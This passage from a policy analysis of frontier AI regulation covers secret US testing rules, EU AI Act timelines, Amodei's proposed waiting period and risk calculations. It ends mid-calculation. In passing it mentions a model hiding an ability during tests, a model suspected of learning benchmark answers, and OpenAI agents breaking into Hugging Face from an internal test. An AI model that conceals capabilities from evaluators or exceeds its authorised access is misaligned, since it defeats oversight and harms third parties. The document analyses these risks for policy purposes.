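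The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add filters after release but cannot recall copies of an open one, so review before release matters more for open models. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which publish open models, as opposed to early restrictions. They think open models help defenders and keep a few closed companies from controlling the market. Those benefits are a reason not to ban open models, but they give little reason to exempt them from testing.

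Officials disclosed little in the following months. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public could not tell which models it covered.

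The White House published a separate document on 29 September, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary safety commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. A new federal task force is to implement this accord and may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Neither step made the NSA's threshold public.

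### How voluntary is it?

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to take both offline. Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. News came on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release.

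The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the programme is voluntary in name only. A company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's best product will probably agree to the next request. The think tank often criticises the administration, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University whom 高 cites, calls the arrangement a "soft compliance" system, in which companies cannot really refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk.

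The benchmark did not exist yet in June, so the shutdown was not an application of the new trigger. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that no formal test or agreed threshold supported the decision, which apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards. The article calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, partly because the shutdown came after customers had started using the model.

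The legal basis was also doubtful. Just Security argues that the administration could not have created a permit requirement unless an existing statute authorized it or Congress passed a new one, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. Export law was an alternative, but Harvard Law Review considers it a strained fit. Export rules assign items to listed categories, and the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

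The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The government acted within days, which no statute discussed so far would have allowed. But because the power had no stated threshold, developers couldn't know in advance what to avoid, and they had no obvious way to show that they had fixed the problem.

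### Secrecy and the advantage of incumbents

More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories, since officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that has read the rules can plan its security and release dates around them, while a startup has to guess what they are and doesn't know how to become a trusted partner.

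The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects more generally that outsiders can't find mistakes in a "black-boxed" evaluation if they don't know the criteria or the reasoning. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could deliberately abuse the process by delaying one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or by giving early access to one political party and not the other, and that the public would never find out.

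A detailed test of hacking ability is also a list of useful attacks, and models could learn the answers in training, as OpenAI suspected Astra had done. These are good reasons to hide the test questions and perhaps the passing score, but not how long a review lasts, how a company can contest the result, or how the government picks trusted partners. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, notes that the thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not.

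Most smaller companies probably have no covered model for now and so have nothing to comply with, as the framework's defenders can point out. This is less reassuring to a small developer whose next model might qualify and whose larger competitors already know the procedure.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a compromise that would keep the benchmark classified. The NSA's director now sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and nobody outside the agency can catch errors. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres would check the assessments, because they have security clearances and take no money from the developers. The government would still make the final decision, but it would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time, though the centres already have the staff and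 secure facilities.

The US government has so far moved in the other direction. Officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Making a trigger binding

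Only Congress can turn the American trigger into a lasting legal duty. A Senate draft from September 2026 would give the government power to block models. According to 高, Anthropic supports such a power, along with mandatory testing and independent evaluation. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily if the government disclosed the decision and courts could review it. It would also consider letting Congress overturn the decision.

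The effect of a capability trigger depends largely on whether officials must prove that a model is dangerous or the developer must prove that it is safe. OpenAI acted on Astra, and Anthropic on Claude Opus 4, because they could not rule out a dangerous ability. A statute that let officials block only models they had proved dangerous would have applied to neither case at the time. If the developer instead has to prove safety, an ambiguous test could keep a harmless model off the market for months. Time limits on the government's decision, like the 45-day provisional suspension in the FRONTIER Act, are one way to divide the risk of error between the public and the developer.

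Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

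Like the safety margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy, the precursor list is meant to stop development before the dangerous ability arrives. But a false alarm would have more serious consequences under the bill than under the EU's rules. A model that the EU wrongly classifies as posing systemic risk has to go through more testing and paperwork, while a model with a precursor trait would be illegal. The traits therefore need much tighter definitions than the EU's criteria do. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Sanders, who wants a pause anyway, may not see this as a flaw, but it would make the bill harder to pass.

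### Compute, capability and risk in layers

Koessler and colleagues recommend a layered design in which training compute determines which models are tested and perhaps subject to some basic precautions, and capability determines which safeguards they need. Risk estimates help regulators and companies set the capability thresholds and can also inform decisions about particular models.

Other industries have limits on risk itself. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such thresholds, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

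For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest choosing a limit on risk, mapping the ways a model could lead to harm, and working back to the ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. A simplified example shows how this could work. Let *R* be the largest acceptable increase in the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, *n* the number of serious attempts each year, and *q*₀ the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model. As long as these chances are small, the highest acceptable success rate with the model's help is about

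*q* = *q*₀ + *R* / *n*

Suppose the limit on added risk is one percentage point a year, attackers make 40 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success without AI. Then *q*, the highest acceptable success rate with the model's help, is 0.01% + 1%/40 = 0.035%. A model reaches the capability threshold when it makes attackers three and a half times as likely to succeed. If safeguards block the model's help in nine out of ten attempts, the added risk falls by a factor of ten. The acceptable success rate for the remaining attempts then rises to 0.26%, so a much more capable model would be acceptable, but only with those safeguards.

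The result depends heavily on the guessed inputs. With 400 attempts a year instead of 40, the acceptable success rate without safeguards drops to 0.0125%, only a quarter above the starting rate. Nobody knows the number of attempts to within a factor of ten, which illustrates why Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions rather than determine them. They also warn that a company facing a strict limit has a reason to produce low estimates.

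Even a rough risk estimate is useful because it forces a company to say how likely a harm is, whereas current frameworks mostly address whether the harm is possible. It can also show that a company is tolerating far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, which is hard to see when each threshold describes a different capability. If a company or regulator sets the risk limit before the test results arrive, it is harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set that limit.

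Maldonado agrees that compute is a poor guide but would instead have Congress direct CAISI to define frontier models by relevant capabilities, in consultation with industry, and to update the definition regularly. This is meant to keep the category small, so that developers of ordinary models don't have to pay for audits and risk frameworks, and to include dangerous models that took little compute to train.

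Such a definition would age better than a fixed number of operations, but it leaves open how anyone would know which models meet it. Someone would still have to choose which models to test, and the layered design uses compute to do that. Maldonado's two aims can also conflict. The models at the technological frontier will always be few, but the number that can help with a cyberattack will probably keep growing. A definition that stays narrow by following the frontier would eventually exclude models that are still dangerous.

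### Do the layers close the gaps?

| Case | Compute trigger alone | Capability trigger alone | Compute first, then a capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large but harmless model | Full duties | No added safeguards | A test and basic precautions |
| A small distilled model that can help make a weapon | No duties | Safeguards, if somebody tests it | No duties |
| A large model that hides an ability during tests | Full duties | No added safeguards | Basic precautions only |
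| A large model that gains an ability a year after release | Full duties from the start | Safeguards, if somebody retests it | Basic precautions, then safeguards if somebody retests it |
| A biased hiring tool built on a small model | No duties | No duties | No duties |

Combining a compute threshold with capability tests works best for a large, harmless model, which faces a test instead of the full set of duties. It also gives some protection when a test fails to detect a danger, because precautions based on compute apply whatever the result. It does not help with a dangerous small model distilled from a larger one, which can fall below the threshold. If only models above the threshold are tested, either the threshold or the test can miss a dangerous model.

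Suppose that 90% of dangerous models are above the compute threshold and that tests detect the danger in 80% of the dangerous models they examine. The combined system finds

0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

of them, fewer than the 80% it would find by testing every model. What the compute filter buys is a much smaller testing bill. As distillation and better training methods spread, the 90% will fall, and the combined figure will fall with it.

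The EU can partly compensate for the dangerous models its compute threshold misses by using its power to designate models below the threshold. If officials hear about half of those models and test them too, the share of dangerous models caught rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or four percentage points, to 76%. Half is optimistic unless someone is assigned to look for them, for example by running cheap tests on popular small models and on models distilled from known dangerous ones. Lowering the threshold until it covered 97% of dangerous models would catch slightly more, just under 78%, but officials would have to test many more harmless models.

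## Whether duties start at training, internal use or release

A duty that began only when a model went on sale would come too late, even if its trigger caught every dangerous model. By then the developer may have been running the model on its own computers for months.

A developer plans the training run, trains the model, tests it, uses it internally, releases it and later modifies it. These stages can overlap, since some staff may start using a model while others are still testing it.

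Suppose Heron's developer, now a company with more than $500 million in revenue, builds a successor, Heron 2, using 2 × 10^26 operations, above both the European and the American thresholds. The developer settles the plan on 10 January 2027, trains the model from 1 March to 1 June, and tests it for two weeks. From 15 June, its engineers use Heron 2 to write code and run experiments for the next model. A few partner companies get access on 1 November, and the public gets access on 1 December. In March 2028, the developer retrains Heron 2 to handle software tools better.

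| Stage | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Notice to the Commission | None | None |
| Training | Risk assessment begins | Safety framework and incident reports | Developer may ask whether the model qualifies |
| Internal testing | Risk assessment continues | The same | The same |
| Internal use | Unclear if the company never releases the model | Also summaries of risk assessments, sent to the state | None specific to internal use |
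| Release | Remaining duties begin | Transparency report | Government access for up to 30 days before partners get the model |
| Later modification | Risk assessment continues | New transparency report if the change is substantial | None |

### What "placing on the market" leaves out

Most of the AI Act's duties depend on "placing on the market", which the Act defines as first making a system or model available on the EU market. A free chatbot counts if a company supplies it as part of its business, but engineers' use of Heron 2 on their employer's own servers does not.

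For models that pose systemic risk, some duties start sooner. Heron 2's developer knows from its plan that the model will pass the compute threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 24 January 2027, five weeks before training starts. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, developers should estimate training compute before the main run. The model's life begins when that run starts, and the developer must assess and reduce systemic risks from then on. A company that signs the EU's voluntary code of practice must also finish a written safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, run lighter tests at set points during development, and send the AI Office a report on the model before release.

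But all of this assumes the developer will eventually release the model in the EU. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company still uses only for research, development or prototyping. The preamble, however, says that models with systemic risk should always carry the relevant duties, even though it exempts some purely internal uses of other models. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. If the developer kept Heron 2 for its own research, lawyers could therefore argue either way about whether the EU's rules applied.

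The EU AI Act covers internal use more clearly for hiring tools than for models used only inside a laboratory. Its rules for AI systems also cover "putting into service", which includes a company's first use of its own system. Once the high-risk duties apply, an employer that builds a hiring tool and uses it only on its own applicants will have to comply, but a laboratory that uses an unreleased model to build a stronger one may not have to.

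### State reports and a federal window

SB 53 requires a transparency report by the time a developer makes a model available to outsiders, but some of its duties also cover internal use. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model evades the company's controls. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing.

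For Heron 2, the state might receive a summary covering internal use in September 2027, more than a month before the transparency report is due by 1 November, when the partner companies get access. This is an advantage over a rule that starts at release, but the state gets only a summary of the company's own assessment, and the law gives officials no power to stop the internal use.

New York's framework must also cover internal use, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The version that the legislature passed would also have banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul's amendments removed the ban. The ban would have started at deployment, so a developer could have obeyed it while using such a model internally.

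Executive Order 14409 applies to models under development, but it counts the window for government access back from the planned release to partners. LaCasse explains in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that the signed order cut this window to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier draft. According to a Politico report that LaCasse cites, President Trump had planned to sign the 90-day version on 21 May but rejected it after speaking with David Sacks. Politico also reported a three-way split in the administration, in which Sacks favoured innovation, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles wanted the voluntary first look that the order largely adopted.

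With a 30-day window, officials could get access to Heron 2 on 2 October 2027, 109 days after the engineers started using it. A 90-day window would have given them access on 3 August, still seven weeks after internal use began. The shorter window gives the government two months less for testing, but neither would have let officials test the model before internal use began. The unpublished framework reportedly asks developers to limit employees' access during the review, which would help for 30 days at most.

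### Months of work before release

Internal use mattered less when staff mainly used a new model to draft emails or short pieces of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company now delegates a growing share of AI development to its models. In June 2026, its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

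If Heron 2 doubles the speed of its developer's research, the developer will make about eleven months' worth of unaided progress in the five and a half months between internal use and public release. By the time the transparency report on Heron 2 comes out, the developer may have a stronger model that no public report describes.

Unreleased models can also do damage directly, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an internal test in July 2026.

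Delaying a release for safety can lengthen the time between a model's first internal use and its release. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This protects the public from misuse, but a developer can keep using an unreleased model internally, and any duty that starts at release does not yet apply. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem, since it has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

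### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a federal law that would apply much earlier. The essay builds on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, in which he argued that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

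*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a defined procedure for these decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Critics made a similar complaint about the sudden export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

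The proposal also includes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

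A time limit removes the need to decide which kinds of AI help are acceptable. Companies have used AI for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, so a ban on all AI help with AI research would be hard to justify. Under the waiting period, Heron 2's engineers could keep using the original Heron for such work. They could start using Heron 2 for it on a date between 31 July and 30 August, instead of on 15 June.

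The wait delays progress by less than its own length, because research continues with the older model. If the new model would make research *r* times as fast, a wait of *W* days costs

delay = *W* × (1 − 1/*r*)

A 60-day wait to use a new model would delay research by 12 days if the model makes research 25% faster, and by 30 days if it doubles the speed. Each new generation of models would add its own delay.

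Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, apply the idea in a detailed forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Because the two analyses use closely related models, their rough agreement is weak confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. Still, the delays in both are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

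Because the wait applies only to "significantly" more capable models, a developer might avoid it by using a series of small updates, each too minor to trigger it. Ten successive improvements of 5% compound to 63%. Lifland's estimate assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, which Lifland admits is generous.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, during which its safety and security researchers can use a new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short, and imagines a takeoff that needs only six more generations of models. Six such waits would delay that takeoff by at most 84 days, and by less if research continues in the meantime. The wait wouldn't delay Heron 2's developer, which spends those two weeks testing anyway. Lifland, however, calls the experiment's effect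 "non-negligible" and the practice useful.

Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Because other research continues, Lifland estimates, using a model, that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. Lifland would prefer limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research and an early pause to make time for negotiations with China.

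### The charge of regulatory capture

VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, often by keeping out their competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised a related concern about the September essay, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that the unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself.

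The charge has some merit. Outside tests and resident evaluators cost a rich company relatively little but could be a serious burden for a small one near the frontier. The waiting period has the opposite effect because it most burdens the company with the best new model. That company may well be Anthropic, though for now it has accepted less than a quarter of the shortest wait it recommends for everyone.

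The rest of the proposal fits the charge less well. According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas and thinks complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want a single weak federal standard and protection from liability.

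### Judging a model before it exists

A harder objection is that early duties apply to models whose abilities nobody knows yet. If officials wanted to block Heron 2 on 1 March 2027, the model would not exist yet, so they would have no test results from it and the developer could not test it to prove them wrong. Lifland thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable with the current science of risk assessment, but would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

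The objection is much weaker against duties that concern the developer's own precautions. Before training starts, an inspector can check whether the developer guards its model weights, monitors its AI agents and has a plan for shutting them down. Amodei's proposed risk assessments cover alignment, monitoring and security, and the developer can describe much of its monitoring and security work in advance. Tests of dangerous abilities can come later, at intervals during training and again before internal use. By 15 June, Heron 2's developer has a finished model and two weeks of results, so a lack of knowledge about the model is a poor reason to delay a full assessment until release.

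Blocking a training run before it starts would usually have to depend on evidence from earlier models. That evidence is imperfect but sometimes substantial. For example, by the time the developer settles its plan for Heron 2 in January 2027, outside testers have already found that the original Heron can help an attacker break into company networks.

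## Why laws include waiting periods, and what the wait costs

After legislators choose what triggers a duty and when in a model's life it starts, they usually give companies and regulators time to prepare. Preparation makes the rules work better, but developers keep improving their models in the meantime.

### Three dates for one set of duties

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models take effect in three steps:

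| Date | What changes | Who gains from the wait before it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers owe the duties for new models | Developers, which had a year from the Act's entry into force to prepare |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate, order corrections and impose fines | The Commission, which had to hire staff, and developers that were not ready |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply | Companies still offering those older models |

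*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office could deal with developers only informally during the year without enforcement. Mätzler, drawing on experience representing developers, calls supervision in this period "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This suited companies whether or not they were preparing in good faith. Firms that build products on other companies' models benefited less, because developers owed them technical documentation but the Commission could not make a developer hand it over. The AI Office announced a complaints channel for these firms only when enforcement began, according to the European Commission.

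The Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it and, in the most serious cases, have it taken off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Christoph estimates that this would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after it got the power to do so, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Fines may take much longer. Christoph draws a comparison with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The enforcement lag therefore understates how long a company can go without being fined for a breach.

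The extra time for older models is easier to justify for some duties than for others. Every developer must publish a summary of its training content, and a company that trained a model in 2023 may not have kept good enough records to write one quickly. It's harder to see why the same company needs two years to test that model for dangerous abilities, since it can test an old model as easily as a new one.

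### What the time is for

Missing standards were the main reason for postponing the high-risk duties, but they can't explain the wait for general-purpose models. The duties for those models started without standards, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any, according to the European Parliament. The Commission instead points developers to the voluntary code of practice, a practical guide that doesn't carry the presumption of compliance that harmonised standards do.

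The code was also late, winning approval only one day before the duties began (HaystackID, 2026). Developers had seen the text a few weeks earlier, which left them little time to set up a process for assessing systemic risk. Part of the year without enforcement therefore made up for the Commission's own delay.

A law may also require more qualified people than the field has. Illinois put off its outside audits until 2028, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says will give the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. A firm date helps because few people will train as auditors of frontier models, and few firms will hire them, until they expect customers.

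Waiting periods are also meant to provide legal certainty. A company that knows in 2025 what it must do in 2026 can budget, design its products and write supplier contracts accordingly. This benefit depends on the date not changing. An employer that hired compliance staff for the original high-risk date of August 2026 spent the money sixteen months early, while a competitor that did nothing saved it.

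Finally, legislators and regulators may learn something during the wait that improves the rules.

### Regulators' capacity

If the year without enforcement was meant to let the Commission build up its staff, the results were modest. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Other counts include more of the office, such as the total of 71 in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) for the two units that handle compliance and the risks of advanced models.

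More staff are coming, though accounts differ on when. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported an expansion of 38 people. Politis reported that about 40 posts would become available during 2027, probably in the same round of hiring. Filling them all would bring the two units to roughly 111 people. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The scientific panel of 60 outside experts that supports the office first met only shortly before enforcement began.

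National governments were slower. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact for enforcing the Act, according to a European Parliament briefing reported by Yicai. The deadline had been 2 August 2025, so 19 of the 27 countries were about seven months late. The delay matters little for general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises directly, but a great deal for hiring tools and most other high-risk systems.

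Supporters of waiting can cite these figures to argue that it would be pointless to start enforcing a law with so few people, while opponents can argue that governments had time and did not use it. The opponents' argument fits the contact points better, since naming an office requires no scientific progress. The supporters' argument is more plausible for the evaluation unit, because few people can test a frontier model and AI companies pay them very well.

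*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that tight budgets and a lack of staff had hampered enforcement. A longer wait would do little about the fears over competitiveness.

### How far models advance during a wait

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long human experts take to do them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

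Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over a wait of *w* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*w*/*d*)

METR's original estimate, in 2025, was a doubling every seven months, based on the trend since 2019. The two rates give very different results:

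| Wait | Example from the AI Act | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | From the start of the general-purpose duties to their enforcement | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 16 months | Postponement of the duties for listed high-risk uses | 22-fold | 4.9-fold |
| 24 months | Extra time for older general-purpose models | 100-fold | 11-fold |

The extra time applies only to models that already existed in August 2025, so the hundredfold figure is less alarming than it looks. Those models have not become a hundred times better at long tasks since then, although better tools may have helped them somewhat, as happened with Heron. The newer models that account for most of the growth had to comply at once. The 12-month row is the most relevant because the Commission couldn't enforce the duties against any model during that year, including the newest.

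### How reliable the doubling time is

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But small errors compound, so a doubling time within 10% of 3.6 months could mean that the time horizon grows anywhere from 8-fold to 13-fold over 12 months, and from 67-fold to 170-fold over 24 months.

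The horizons are less certain than the trend. If the human times were consistently off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters less for a waiting period, because growth from one year to the next stays the same if every horizon is wrong by the same factor.

A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed the easy range some time ago, so it can't explain the recent growth in their horizons.

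The most serious challenge comes from work outside the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the task lengths implied by the benchmarks are 33 times those found at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The horizon for real work at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but a widening one means that the tenfold figure is too high for ordinary work. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, but Epoch AI gives a reason to expect a similar pattern. Developers can train models most easily on tasks with answers that a computer can check, so progress may be slower on other tasks.

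### Why task length is not danger

Task length would be a poor measure of danger even if it could be measured perfectly. METR's tasks come largely from software work. A model that can do a month of bookkeeping isn't necessarily more dangerous than one that can do an hour of it, while a single short answer about a pathogen could do great harm. The danger also depends on the developer's safeguards and on whether defenders have the same tools as attackers. METR (2026) similarly warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation.

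Task length matters more for some dangers than for others. Breaking into a company's network takes many steps, so a model that loses track after an hour will usually fail, but a hiring tool needs only seconds to reject an applicant. If the tool from the opening example costs rejected applicants €50 million a year, a sixteen-month delay allows at most about €67 million of harm, regardless of how time horizons change. The amount depends on how many employers use the tool.

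The growth figures are better evidence that regulators' knowledge will go out of date during the wait than that the wait will cause harm. A regulator that spends a year preparing to supervise models with a two-hour horizon may find, when enforcement begins, that the leading models have a horizon of twenty hours.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, rules can change it fairly easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what the rules should require. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

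The AI Act's history illustrates the first half of the dilemma. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 as a law about uses, and Parliament and the Council later added the chapter on general-purpose models. If the EU had passed the original text quickly, it would have had an early law with a large gap in its coverage. Open models illustrate the second half, because nobody can recall the copies once a danger is discovered.

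Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. Economists have a related idea called option value, which Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation. If one of two choices cannot be undone and better information is expected, it can be worth avoiding the irreversible choice for now, even if it looks slightly better on present evidence.

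Option value can support either waiting or acting early on AI. A company can't recover the money it spends rebuilding a product to satisfy a badly written rule, but deaths and the theft of model weights can't be undone either. The loss from a premature rule is limited to roughly what companies spend on it and the products they abandon, and legislators can repeal the rule, as the Digital Omnibus shows. The loss from a catastrophe has no such limit. Option value is therefore a reason to wait when the feared harm is modest or repairable, and to act early when the harm could be permanent and very large.

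Defenders of waiting periods tend to overlook that keeping options open is valuable only if somebody learns something in the meantime. In the first year of the general-purpose duties, the Commission could not compel developers to tell it anything, so it probably learned less than it could have. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Yicai reported MEP Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had found out from a company's blog post. Enforceable duties might not have helped in that case, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. Still, a legislature could make the duties to provide information enforceable immediately and delay the more expensive safeguards. Reporting on tests it has already run costs a company little, and the reports would help officials decide what the later rules should require.

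### When waiting is worth it

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the chance of severe harm. Suppose that a legislature can make a safety duty enforceable now or in a year. Starting now costs an extra *K* = €400 million, because companies will have to redo work when official guidance arrives. There is a probability *p* of a severe accident during the year, with damage of *D* = €50 billion. Enforcing the duty would prevent a share *s* = 40% of such accidents. Waiting is the cheaper choice if

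*p* × *s* × *D* < *K*

The two sides are equal when

*p* = *K* / (*s* × *D*) = 0.4 / (0.4 × 50) = 2%

If the chance of an accident is 1%, waiting costs €200 million in expected damage and saves €400 million, so the legislature should wait. If the chance is 5%, waiting costs €1 billion for the same saving, so the legislature should act now. But nobody can currently tell a 1% risk of this kind from a 5% one with much confidence.

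The break-even probability also depends on the other inputs. If the regulator has so few staff that enforcement would prevent only 10% of accidents, the break-even probability rises from 2% to 8%. A lack of capacity is a real argument for waiting, but a government could keep using that argument indefinitely by not hiring anyone. If the damage would be €500 billion instead of €50 billion, the break-even probability falls from 2% to 0.2%. People who think no sum of money could make up for the harm should use a larger *D*, which lowers the break-even probability further.

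The calculation also treats the wait as all or nothing. Suppose instead that the chance of an accident is 0.2% in the first quarter and doubles every quarter, which adds up to 3% over the year. Suppose too that each quarter of preparation saves €100 million. The other assumptions stay the same:

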